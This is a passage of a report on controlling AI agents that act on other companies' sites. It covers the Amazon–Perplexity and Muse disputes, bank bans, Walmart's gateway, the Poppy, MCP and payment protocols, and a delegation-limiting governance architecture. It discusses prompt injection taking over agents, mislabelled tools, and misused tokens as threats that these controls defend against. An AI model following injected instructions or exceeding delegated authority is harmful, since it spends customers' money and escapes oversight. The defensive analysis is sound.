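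According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for using the site. Only the customer's computer communicates with Amazon. The appeal judges therefore held that the customer had accessed Amazon with the help of a tool, and that Perplexity had not accessed it. In the Facebook case, by contrast, the outside company's own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook's platform.

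The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could turn ordinary people who use agents into criminals (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They found Amazon's security concerns unconvincing and thought its other evidence of harm, that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price, was weak.

Perplexity's victory is narrow because the court considered only whether Amazon was likely to win under two anti-hacking laws. Cooley points out that an agent with more autonomy, or one whose maker's servers contact the site directly, could still violate those laws. The judges also noted in a footnote that Amazon could continue to regulate access through its terms of service.

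The Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case on 10 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then filed an amended complaint, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. On 1 December, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that the trial judge had dismissed some of the amended claims but allowed those about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed.

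### Amazon blocks Muse

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can shop, send emails and fill in forms, on 8 September 2026. On the evening of 20 September, shoppers who sent it to Amazon got a popup that read, "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use." *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) first reported the block. Amazon had earlier asked Meta to remove the site from Muse, and Meta had declined.

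The popup relies on contract law, which the Ninth Circuit had left available to Amazon. But the contract is with the shopper. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* points out that all of Amazon's complaints are about Meta, which never agreed to the Conditions of Use.

Meta may also be in a weaker position than Perplexity under the anti-hacking laws. The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access* describes Muse as running on a virtual machine with its own browser. People can use it through WhatsApp, so the browser presumably runs on servers Meta controls rather than on the shopper's phone. If so, Muse contacts Amazon directly, and Cooley warns that this arrangement could still count as access by the company.

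### Identification, passwords and customer choice

Amazon's first objection is that Muse doesn't identify itself. Amazon's terms require agents to include identifying text in their requests, but Muse omits it, and Meta has written that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity". Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and accept a restaurant's decision not to take part. According to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*, Perplexity argues that an agent inherits its user's permissions, so someone who may shop at Amazon may send an agent to do it.

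An agent's maker has an obvious reason not to identify it to a shop that will then block it. The text Amazon requires is also poor proof of identity. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine compares it to asking someone to state their name at an unmonitored door, because any program could send the same text. A shop needs a signature or another credential that an impostor can't copy.

The dispute over passwords is partly a misunderstanding. Amazon says Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because they are kept in secure storage and the agent can use them without seeing them. Both statements can be true, since Meta's system can hold a password that the language model never reads.

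Hiding the password from the model makes it harder for a prompt injection to steal. But an agent that has logged in can still do harm without it, and Amazon says Muse can reach account pages and order history. To guard against this, Meta has Muse ask the user to confirm purchases and other sensitive actions, and a second agent, Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Amazon can't observe either check, so when it receives an order from a customer's account, it has to trust that Meta's software asked the customer first.

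In the Perplexity appeal, Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The digital rights group EFF, which filed a brief in the case, agrees that the user operates the tool. Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, is less sure how much weight this should carry. He thinks websites need some legal power to keep out hostile software, but expects them to claim too much of it. Stricter terms of service could also put shoppers at legal risk for using an agent on a site whose rules they haven't read.

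### JPMorgan and other banks

Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, announced on 13 October 2026 that the bank would not let outside agents act in customers' accounts. "You don't want rogue agents, and it could be thousands of them," he told analysts, as quoted in Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. An agent can still read some data, such as balances, through a service like Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts, but it can't send money or pay bills.

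Other banks followed within a week. According to The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*, Citigroup doesn't allow outside agents to log in or make transactions, and the brokerage Charles Schwab said that 10 to 20 times a week it blocks agents trying to move clients' money. Wells Fargo allows agents at the customer's risk, and its terms treat every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer.

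The banks' security argument is stronger than Amazon's, because a mistaken transfer is usually harder to undo than a mistaken order. A bank also can't tell a customer from an agent that logs in with the customer's password. Microsoft addresses this problem inside a company by giving agents their own identities in the staff directory, but a bank can't add Meta's agent to its directory.

Banks have money at stake too. Agents could move savings from accounts that pay about 0.1% into ones that pay 3.3% or more, which by one estimate would cost banks $47 billion a year. JPMorgan is testing its own tool, Smart Cash, that moves customers' money to earn more, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts*. Customers may therefore get some of the same service from the bank's own software.

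### Walmart's Agent Gateway

Walmart took the opposite approach on 21 October. The newsletter AI Central reports that Walmart's Agent Gateway, an MCP server, gives approved agents from ChatGPT, Gemini and Muse direct access to products and checkout at Walmart and its warehouse chain Sam's Club. The agent doesn't need the customer's purchase history and can't access payment details.

Walmart planned to add Agent Profiles in November. A customer creates a profile for each agent, then sets a spending cap or requires approval for every purchase. The account lists the agent's purchases separately from the customer's own. These controls are much like those in the refund rule, except that the customer sets the limit and gives the approval. Walmart holds the profile, so it can apply the cap even if a prompt injection has taken over the agent.

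A Walmart cap presumably counts only purchases at Walmart, so it doesn't limit the customer's total spending across shops. The retailer's separate limits for its two refund agents have the same gap, since neither limits the combined total. To cap spending across shops, the customer would need a limit in the agent itself or on the payment card.

Walmart also deals with mistakes differently from the banks. Its returns policy covers purchases by agents, even when the agent didn't act as intended. Under JPMorgan's new terms, which take effect in January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does. A customer can therefore return a coffee machine that an agent bought by mistake at Walmart, but may have to bear the loss if an agent manages to get into their Chase account and pays the wrong person.

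Shopify has a simpler form of approval. Agents can fill in its checkout, but the buyer must confirm the total on the page before the order goes through.

### The Personal Agent Protocol, step by step

Meta and Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, announced the Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy, on 6 October 2026. According to the protocol's website, a company must currently either block an agent or let it do anything the customer can. Poppy adds options in between. For example, a hotel could let any agent search for rooms, but show reservations only after the customer signs in and take a booking only with the customer's approval.

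poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), an independent tracker, sets out how a visit works under draft 0.1, which appeared on 9 October. Suppose the customer with the broken coffee machine sends a personal agent to ask for the $340 refund:

1. The retailer publishes a file at a fixed location on its website, `/.well-known/poppy.json`. The file lists the ways to sign in and the routes an agent may use.
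2. The customer's agent reads the file and starts as a guest. It can ask about the returns policy without an account.
3. To request the refund, the agent needs the customer's account. The customer signs in through OAuth, using the retailer's page or credentials arranged with the agent beforehand.
4. The customer decides whether the agent may only view the account (read-only access) or also make changes (write access). A refund request would presumably need write access.
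5. The agent continues by the route the retailer has chosen, such as its web pages, a programming interface or the retailer's own agent.

The retailer's refund agent might therefore receive the request from another agent, but the refund agent's limits would not change. The customer's consent allows the personal agent to ask for $340, but a supervisor still has to approve the payment.

Poppy is meant to have agents identify themselves to the business, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra’s Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents*. OAuth suits this because each program that requests access has its own identifier, so the retailer can record that an agent made the request.

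Anyone who copies an ordinary OAuth token can use it. An OAuth extension called DPoP prevents this by binding the token to a key, much as Google ties its agents' tokens to certificates. The agent creates a pair of keys and keeps the private key, and the server that issues the token links the token to the public key. The agent then signs each request with its private key, and the retailer refuses any request whose signature doesn't match. DPoP works only if both sides support it.

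Draft 0.1 is less precise than Walmart's profiles. Customers can't yet allow "purchases up to $200" or "refunds but no address changes", because the only levels are read-only and write. The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol* lists finer permissions among possible additions, along with payments that don't share card details with the agent. The option to sign in with credentials set up in advance could also prolong the password dispute if it means the agent's maker stores a password.

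### What the payment protocols prove

Visa, Mastercard and Google have built protocols for the payment itself. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an agent signs its requests to a shop's website, and the shop checks the signature against a public key. Mastercard Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token for a particular registered agent. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses mandates, which are records that the customer signs cryptographically. A mandate can cover a specific basket or set conditions for a later purchase, such as a maximum price.

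| Protocol | The agent | The customer | The purchase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | The signature comes from an agent that Visa recognises | The request can carry details that help the shop recognise an existing customer | The signature shows whether the agent is browsing or paying, but not that the customer approved the basket |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | The token belongs to an agent registered with Mastercard | The customer has linked a card to this agent | The payment uses a token issued for agent purchases |
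| Google Agent Payments Protocol | The payment record shows that an agent took part; the companies involved decide which agents to trust | The customer's signature is on the mandate | The mandate shows the basket or the conditions that the customer signed |

Suppose a customer asks an agent to replace the coffee machine for no more than $340, and the agent tries to buy one for $940. Visa's signature would still be valid, because the agent is genuine. A Google mandate with a $340 limit would show that the purchase broke the customer's instructions, if someone in the payment chain checks it. None of the three schemes can prove that the customer read a basket before signing it.

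Poppy governs how an agent signs in, while the other three standards mostly govern how it pays, so AI Central overstates the conflict when it counts all four as competitors. The standards also share supporters. Poppy's early partners included Shopify, Walmart, the payment company Stripe, the customer-service software company Genesys, the mortgage lender Rocket and the agent maker Instinct. By 9 October it had 35 design partners, among them OpenAI, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal. Stripe is also a partner in Visa's protocol.

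Agreeing to help shape the protocol doesn't oblige a design partner to let agents onto its site. Visa claims to cover about 175 million merchants, but that figure probably counts shops that take Visa cards, many of which may never check an agent's signature. According to PYMNTS, only 23% of merchants can clearly identify traffic from AI.

### Why neither side can set the rules alone

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an Australian government-funded report, distinguishes three situations by how much governance the agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations bring agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. In open environments, agents use public infrastructure and no central authority governs them. The report is mainly about agents dealing with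 other agents, but the distinction also helps separate cases in which an agent acts on another company's website.

The retailer's refund agent is under singular governance, so the retailer can change the rule, the tool or the agent if the agent makes a bad payment. Muse on Amazon is much closer to an open environment. Amazon can block traffic that looks like Muse, but it can't inspect how Meta stores passwords or make Muse ask before each purchase. Meta can do both, but it can't make Amazon accept an order. As Reid and colleagues argue, a single organisation can apply fewer of the controls itself as agents cross these boundaries.

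The courts haven't settled whether agents may act on another company's site. The Ninth Circuit weakened one of Amazon's legal arguments, which relies on anti-hacking laws, but it gave agents no right to enter the site, and Amazon doesn't need those laws to block agents by technical means.

Walmart's gateway is closer to federated governance, since the makers of approved agents accept its terms. But Walmart writes those terms itself, and another shop may write different ones. Poppy would give agents a common way to find and follow each company's rules, but each company would still decide what to allow. There is also no widely adopted way yet to prove an agent's identity across organisations, a problem NIST is also studying.

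### Amazon's security reasons and its market position

*Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Perplexity told the appeals court Amazon was stifling competition to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads. Amazon has a motive to do this. PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit* puts its advertising revenue at $68.6 billion, much of which depends on people seeing sponsored products while they browse, and Amazon also has its own shopping assistant, Alexa for Shopping.

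Amazon's security reasons can be valid even if it also wants to protect its ad revenue. The banks, which don't depend on shopping ads, object to stored passwords on similar grounds. Amazon also seems to follow its own rule in at least one case. Its Buy for Me feature, which buys from other brands' websites, identifies itself and lets brands opt out.

However, Amazon's stated reasons don't explain everything it blocks. If the main problem were undisclosed agents, Amazon should be more willing to admit those that identify themselves. In September, its robots.txt, a file that lists which pages automated visitors may fetch, listed 99 agents by name, and Amazon barred all of them from the entire site. Search Engine Journal lists GoogleAgent-Shopping among them. Giving a name therefore isn't enough to get in, but this doesn't prove a commercial motive, because many of the other agents only collect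 pages and a named agent could still mishandle passwords.

Walmart's gateway is stronger evidence because Walmart faces many of the same risks as Amazon and responded with a route that keeps payment details away from the agent and lets customers limit spending. Amazon could presumably build something similar. Amazon has also complained that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages, which is more a commercial objection than a security one.

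Security is a plausible reason for Amazon to refuse Muse in its current form, but Amazon's market position better explains why it offers outside agents no approved way to use its site. PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* reports that Amazon has signalled openness to working with outside agents in future. If Meta gave Muse a verifiable identity and stopped storing Amazon passwords, and Amazon still refused it, the security explanation would be hard to believe.

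## Shared industry protocols and the controls they leave to vendors

Walmart and Amazon each set their own terms for outside agents, but most large platform vendors now connect agents to tools through the same protocol, MCP. Other shared specifications cover messages between agents, delegated access, policy checks, logs and revoking access. These standards mostly define how a request or credential travels between systems. None can express the whole refund rule, so a vendor could support them all and still decide for itself whether the $340 refund waits for a supervisor.

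### Which parts of agent control have a shared specification

Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have since added support. OpenAI requires developers of ChatGPT apps to use an MCP server, according to Business Standard's *How AI agent marketplaces could become the app stores*. The fifth version of MCP came out on 28 July 2026. By then, developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, four times the rate at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

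Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, lets one agent hand a task to another. McConnon's *AI shops, so you don't drop* describes how Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts open-source projects, and how IBM merged its own agent protocol into it. AI Central's *Ungovernable By Definition* reports that A2A had reached version 1.0 by April 2026, with support from more than 150 organisations. With A2A, the retailer's delivery agent on Amazon could ask its refund agent on Salesforce to repay a customer. The refund agent would still apply any limits its owner had set.

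AuthZEN, from the OpenID Foundation, standardises the question that an enforcement point puts to a policy engine. For the coffee machine, the question might look like this:

```
{
  "subject":  {"type": "agent", "id": "refund-agent"},
  "action":   {"name": "process_refund"},
  "resource": {"type": "order", "id": "A1043"},
  "context":  {"amount": 340}
}
```

The four parts closely match those in an Amazon Cedar request. The policy engine must answer true or false. It can attach details, such as "needs a supervisor", but AuthZEN doesn't define what they mean, so the two programs have to agree on that between themselves. AuthZEN also doesn't standardise the language of the rules, so a retailer that switched policy engines could keep its requests the same but would have to rewrite the rule that sets the $200 limit in the new engine's language.

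OpenTelemetry is an open standard for traces, which link the log entries that different programs make while handling one request. The July version of MCP documents how to send a trace's identifier with a tool call, according to the list of changes from Model Context Protocol (2026). This could connect the fragmented logs of several agents. However, OpenTelemetry's naming rules for agent activity make recording the values inside a tool call optional, partly because they may be sensitive, so a trace can follow the standard without including the $340.

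The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets one system notify another that a login session has ended or a credential has changed. If the retailer disabled its refund agent, the identity provider (the system that manages its logins) could alert the refund service immediately, before the agent's token expired. The refund service's operator would still decide how the service responds.

| Part of control | Shared specification | Status | Who uses or supports it |
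| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calling tools | MCP | Fifth version, July 2026; next due March 2027 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, AWS and others |
| Access to a tool server | MCP authorization, based on OAuth 2.1 | Published but optional; OAuth 2.1 is still a draft | MCP clients and servers that choose to support it |
| Company-wide access to tool servers | Enterprise-Managed Authorization | Stable MCP extension | Okta, Anthropic, Visual Studio Code, and servers such as Figma's and Asana's |
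| Passing tasks between agents | A2A | Version 1.0 | More than 150 organisations, including AWS, Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow |
| Delegating authority to an agent | OAuth token exchange, DPoP and ID-JAG | Token exchange and DPoP are finished; ID-JAG is a draft; MCP's rules for agents are unfinished | Okta and Anthropic use ID-JAG |
| Asking a policy engine for a decision | AuthZEN | Final specification | Makers of policy engines, such as Cerbos and Axiomatics |
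| Recording actions | OpenTelemetry | Tracing is stable; the names for agent activity were still in development at the end of 2025 | AWS, Google and Microsoft, among many others |
| Revoking access | Shared Signals Framework | Final specification since 2025 | Okta and Apple, among others |
| Approval by a person | None that determines who must approve an action or what the approval covers | | Each vendor has its own design |
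| Meaning of a limit such as $200 | None | | Each vendor or customer decides |

AI Central argues that MCP and A2A spread so quickly because companies could adopt them without a licence fee, a certificate or any duty to govern their agents. In September 2026 OpenAI, Huawei and Alibaba each launched an agent platform that uses MCP, but the three platforms run on different processors and models and under different rules about where data may be stored. AI Central fairly describes how little the protocols require overall, but MCP has strict rules for vendors that choose to implement its authorization system.

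### What an MCP token proves

Suppose the retailer puts its refund tool on an MCP server and a customer-service employee connects an agent to it. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the connection works roughly as follows:

1. The agent's MCP client, the part of its software that contacts tools, calls the refund server without a token. The server refuses and tells the client where to find its sign-in details. It should also list the scopes (permissions) that the client needs.
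2. The client learns from those details which authorization server issues tokens for the refund server.
3. The client identifies itself to the authorization server, preferably by giving a web address where its maker has published its details.
4. The client opens a browser, and the employee signs in and agrees to the access. The client's request must name the refund server.
5. The authorization server issues a token, which the client sends with every later request.
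6. The refund server checks that the token is valid, has enough scope and was issued for this particular server.

An MCP server must refuse a token meant for any other system, so an attacker who obtained the agent's token for a calendar server couldn't use it to request refunds. The refund server must also get a separate token for the payment provider instead of forwarding the agent's. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires this separation to stop tokens from being misused across services.

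The same document addresses a version of the confused deputy problem. An MCP server may connect many clients to an outside service under one shared identity. If a user has already approved that identity, an attacker could register a new client and use the earlier approval. The server must therefore ask the user to approve each newly registered client before sending it on to the outside service.

A valid token shows that an authorization server granted certain access to the refund server, but a thief could be presenting it, so the specification recommends tokens that expire quickly. The token also can't show that the employee knew about the $340 refund, because the employee agreed to the access before the agent proposed any refund.

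MCP does give the server a way to ask for more authority when it receives a large refund. A server may choose the required scopes from the values in a call. The retailer's server could accept a $150 refund under an ordinary scope and answer the $340 request with this:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="refunds:large"
```

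The client should then ask the authorization server for a token with the additional scope. If the authorization server gives `refunds:large` only to supervisors, a supervisor would have to sign in, which is close to what the refund rule requires.

But the new token covers large refunds in general. Until it expires, the agent could use it for a $940 refund without asking again, unless the refund server tracks approvals itself. The retailer also invented the name `refunds:large`. Another company's server could use the same name for refunds above $500, and both would comply with MCP.

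Authorization is optional in MCP, so its rules apply only where a vendor has implemented them. They cover servers reached over a network. A server running on the user's own computer should instead take its credentials from that computer's settings. Buyers therefore can't tell from "Supports MCP" on a product page whether anything checks a token.

The July version made individual calls easier to check. Previously, each request depended on a session the client and server had already set up. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now hosts MCP, this left no clean way to decide whether an agent could make a particular call for a particular user without reconstructing the session. Requests are now self-contained, which should suit gateways such as Amazon's. But SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* reports that the change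 moves critical security duties from the protocol to developers and platform operators.

### When nobody is at the browser

The fourth step of the sign-in requires a person to click "agree", but nobody is there to do so when a refund agent works overnight. Model Context Protocol's roadmap (2026), updated on 16 November, acknowledges this problem and says existing servers rely on pasted-in API keys and long-lived tokens.

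The maintainers plan to define how an agent can use its own identity or one that a user has delegated to it, and how it can give a sub-agent only part of its own authority. They plan to build on OAuth work, including DPoP and token exchange. They are also discussing a way to prove that a person is present. A working group on agent identity is still forming. The next version of MCP, originally planned for December 2026, is now planned for 30 March 2027. The roadmap describes its contents as current thinking, not firm commitments.

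The Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension lets a company's administrator decide once which staff may use which Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, so employees don't each have to approve every server. When an employee signs in, the client obtains a signed statement of the employee's identity, called an ID-JAG, and exchanges it for a token at each permitted server. The MCP project's announcement lists Okta as the first supported identity provider, with Anthropic's products and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code among the clients.

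This resembles Microsoft's approach of managing agents through a company directory, but it works across vendors. It also replaces the employee's consent with the administrator's, which is reasonable for company data and tools. But the administrator approves the refund server as a whole, so any limit on individual refunds has to be set elsewhere.

### User consent and risk labels

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) overview says that hosts, the applications in which agents run, must get a user's explicit consent before calling any tool. It also says that the protocol cannot enforce this. The rule is not a formal requirement either, because its "must" is in lower case and, under the specification's conventions, only words in capitals such as "MUST" create formal requirements.

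The Model Context Protocol (MCP) rules for tools (2026) recommend, with a capitalised "SHOULD", that a person be able to refuse a tool call. They don't prescribe how or when the application should ask. An application that asks a person before every refund and one that has a second model review refunds can therefore both use MCP.

A tool's developer can help the application decide by adding labels, which MCP calls annotations. There are four labels about risk:

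| Label | What it tells the application | Assumed if missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool only reads | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Whether its changes may destroy something, as opposed to adding something | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Whether repeating the same call is safe | No |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether it deals with outside systems or people | Yes |

The refund tool shows how much these labels leave unspecified. It isn't read-only, and repeating a call could pay the customer twice. A developer could honestly label it non-destructive because a refund adds a payment record and deletes nothing, even though the shop may never get the money back. The labels also can't distinguish a $20 refund from a $900 one.

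Even when a label is clear, vendors use it differently. If the retailer labelled its refund tool destructive, the same $150 refund could wait for a person's approval on Codex, be blocked on Google's platform by a rule against destructive tools, and go through on Amazon's, where Cedar rules can't refer to the label.

A server can also deliberately mislabel a tool, for example by marking it read-only when it deletes files. When the maintainers first discussed the labels, one of MCP's creators, Justin Spahr-Summers, questioned how an application could use information it couldn't trust. The compromise was to call every label a hint, treat hints as untrusted by default, and leave each application to decide how much weight to give them. Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2026) say the labels "aren't enforcement" and recommend network controls or sandboxes for anything that needs a guarantee.

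The maintainers also point out that labels on individual tools may not reveal a dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and the ability to send messages. Several proposals would add labels to help applications detect this combination. GitHub and OpenAI wrote one of them after encountering gaps in their own use of MCP.

### What the alliances of 2026 commit their members to

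Some of these protocols now belong to industry bodies instead of their inventors. The Linux Foundation announced the Agentic AI Foundation on 9 December 2025 with three founding projects (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025): MCP from Anthropic, the open-source agent goose from the payments company Block, and AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents, from OpenAI. The foundation's top tier of members includes AWS, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to DBTA's *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation*.

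On 22 October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced four more projects, bringing the total to ten. Goodtech's *Agentic AI Foundation* describes what they do:

- **Agent Skills**, from Anthropic, is a format for packaging instructions, scripts and reference material that an agent can load when needed.
- **Open Responses**, from OpenAI, is a common format for requests to language models, so that developers can change models without rewriting their software.
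- **OpenEnv**, from Hugging Face, provides environments for training agents.
- **OpenSandbox**, from Alibaba, runs and monitors untrusted code in isolation.

OpenSandbox is the only project that is mainly a control on what agents do; the others make agents easier to build, train or move. A company that donates a project gives up sole control of it, which matters to competitors who would otherwise depend on a rival's format. OpenAI stresses this point about AGENTS.md. Membership does not oblige a company to use any of the projects, or to require MCP's optional authorization in its products.

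Another group published a draft specification called Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) on 17 June 2026. Its eleven contributors include Google, Microsoft, Salesforce, ServiceNow and Snowflake, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft Back Draft AI Agent Discovery Spec*. ARD works somewhat like a search engine for tools. A developer publishes a description of a tool, a discovery service indexes it, and an agent queries the service for a tool that can do a particular task. The agent then contacts the tool through MCP or another protocol.

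ARD commits its backers to very little control over what agents do after they discover a tool. Salesforce says ARD will help agents determine whether a tool is safe to connect to. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* more cautiously says that ARD doesn't replace authentication, authorization or governance. A company can run its own discovery service and leave out tools it distrusts, but this wouldn't stop an agent from connecting to a tool whose address it already knew.

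Anthropic and OpenAI were not among ARD's initial backers. The Information, as summarised by Digital Today, reported that ARD could help established software companies build AI businesses without losing their customers to those two companies. Sina's *谷歌微软联手推新协议，传统科技巨头借标准战围堵Anthropic和OpenAI* (2026), also drawing on The Information, explains that Anthropic and OpenAI want employees to start their work in Claude and ChatGPT, while Microsoft and Google want that role for their own products. This analysis comes from one news outlet, but it is consistent with the four companies working together on MCP, which doesn't determine whose product employees open first.

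In November, PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported that rivals were working together on further protocols because agents need to talk to each other. Two agents can do so even if they follow different refund limits.

Microsoft's AI Transparency Initiative, announced on 17 November 2026, is more directly about oversight. Microsoft argues that companies often can't reconstruct what happened between a request to an AI model and its result, or check a model's account of its own behaviour. Microsoft (2026) made three promises:

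- It will take a larger part in NIST's work on agent standards.
- It will work with more than 40 organisations to help develop open standards for AI systems that others can verify.
- It will build the results into Microsoft AI, Foundry and Copilot, and let customers use the evidence with other companies' security tools.

The announcement gives no deadline or technical specification. The partners have agreed to collaborate, but not to adopt a particular log format or approval rule. The announcement names five of the partners (Accenture, Adobe, KPMG, Mastercard and Volvo Cars), and none of the five is another platform vendor compared here. The third promise is the easiest to check, because Microsoft controls those products. If it succeeds, the retailer might get better evidence of why its agent proposed a $340 refund, but that evidence wouldn't determine who has to approve the refund.

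### One line in robots.txt, several effects

Companies can adopt the same signal and still give it different effects, as an agreement about AI training shows. In November 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic said they would honour a shared robots.txt entry that a website can use to refuse AI companies permission to train on its content. Until then, a website needed a separate rule for each company's crawler.

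TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* compares the companies' promises. Google plans to treat the shared entry as also blocking Google-Extended, unless the site sets that control separately. Google-Extended, an existing control, also covers the use of pages to support answers in Google's Gemini apps, so a site that objects only to training could lose its links in those answers. Microsoft applies the shared entry only to training and has a separate setting for answers. OpenAI says it will honour the entry for "foundational generative AI training", which sounds narrower than the definition in the draft.

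The start dates also differ. Anthropic has started to honour the entry, OpenAI expects to do so within a few months, Microsoft will begin on 1 February 2027, and Google aims to start that year. An Anthropic engineer wrote the draft, which the Internet Engineering Task Force, the main standards body for internet protocols, has not endorsed.

This is agreement on a protocol without full agreement on what it means, even though the question has only two answers. A shared signal for "this refund needs approval" would leave much more to disagree about, including who approves, how long the approval lasts and what happens if nobody responds.

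### A proposal for one shared decision

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a more complete design. Tallam, of the AI company Kamiwaza, argues that existing policy languages such as Cedar lack several things agents need. They evaluate one request at a time instead of a whole plan. They usually check only the latest caller, even if a person delegated the work to one agent that then passed it to another. They also return only "allow" or "deny". Amazon's temporal policies, released two months later, partly address the first problem by taking earlier calls into account.

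In Tallam's design, a "reasoning plane" makes each decision using the plan, the chain of delegation and the agent's previous actions. Four other planes, for the network, identity, data and the machine where the agent runs, then carry out the decision. Besides allowing or denying an action, the reasoning plane can pause it, escalate it to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the request, defer it until a condition is met, or roll back a completed action.

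Authority can only shrink as one agent delegates to another. Suppose an employee who may refund up to $1,000 authorizes a planning agent to refund up to $500, and that agent authorizes another to refund up to $200. The last agent can't issue a $340 refund, even if an injected instruction tells it to. The reasoning plane could escalate the request to a supervisor. After approval, the identity system might issue a credential for that refund, the network might open a route to the refund service, and the database might reveal only that customer's record. The system would keep one record linking the decision to each action taken to carry it out.

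Tallam built and tested the central policy engine. It limited delegated authority correctly in every trial, kept records complete enough to reconstruct each decision, and made decisions in a few millionths of a second. These results show that the core logic works and is fast, but not that the whole design would protect a working company, because Tallam has not yet tested the design with a live agent and argues for its safety properties without formally proving them.

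The design also depends on every system that carries out a decision, because an action should go ahead only if each relevant plane confirms that it has applied its part. For the retailer, this might mean that Microsoft's directory, Amazon's gateway and Salesforce's database all apply decisions from the same outside program and send it confirmation. Tallam intends to reuse existing controls, and some platforms already have suitable places to connect outside software. Google's gateway can pass decisions to a customer's own software, and Amazon's can run a customer's program before applying its rules. But Salesforce doesn't let customers directly access the software that runs its agent scripts. If one platform can't confirm its part, the retailer has to either stop the refund or let it continue outside the shared system.

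### Whether to standardise now

MCP's maintainers make a good case for trying ideas before standardising them. They ask anyone who proposes a new risk label to explain how it would change an application's behaviour. They also suggest testing the label first as a private field in a company's own products, then returning with evidence from real use.

MCP's history supports this caution. Companies built their systems around the sessions in earlier versions, and the July release removed sessions, giving them 12 months to adapt. A poor standard for approvals could do more harm. If it recorded only that a supervisor had said yes, without the amount or the order, every platform would have the same weakness as Amazon's healthcare sample code, where one approval covers the rest of the session.

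Waiting also has drawbacks. The maintainers admit that ordinary applications will ignore a private field they don't recognise, so such a trial can't show how a label would work across products from different vendors. Developers also keep building while they wait. The announcement of Enterprise-Managed Authorization says that without a universal standard, "everyone invents their own bespoke solution". The pasted keys and long-lived tokens on today's MCP servers are an example, and are less secure than the standard that would replace them.

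Agent identity and delegation look ready for a standard. The necessary OAuth components mostly exist, and what remains is largely agreeing on how to combine them. Risk labels are less ready because their potential users want different things. The maintainers report that developers of autonomous agents find confirmation prompts annoying and prefer sandboxes, while large companies want many more labels.

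Approvals could be partly standardized. Vendors are unlikely to agree soon on which refunds need a supervisor, but they could agree on how to record the supervisor's decision. A useful record would contain the tool, the exact values in the call, the approver's identity and an expiry time, much like the fingerprinted approvals in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*. Amazon's gateway could then verify that a supervisor had approved the $340 refund in Salesforce, even if the two platforms had different rules about when approval is required.

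## Governments: standards work, security guidance and Utah's prescribing pilots

MCP's maintainers cannot make vendors adopt the protocol's optional authorization rules. Governments could impose requirements, but most official work on AI agents so far is voluntary. Companies may ignore both the guidelines from the US standards agency NIST and the guidance from six national cyber agencies. The EU's AI Act is binding, but its logging and human oversight requirements do not apply yet and will not cover most refund agents. The US state of Utah has set much more specific terms. It lets a few companies' AI systems prescribe medicines on condition that physicians check a certain number of prescriptions first.

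### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

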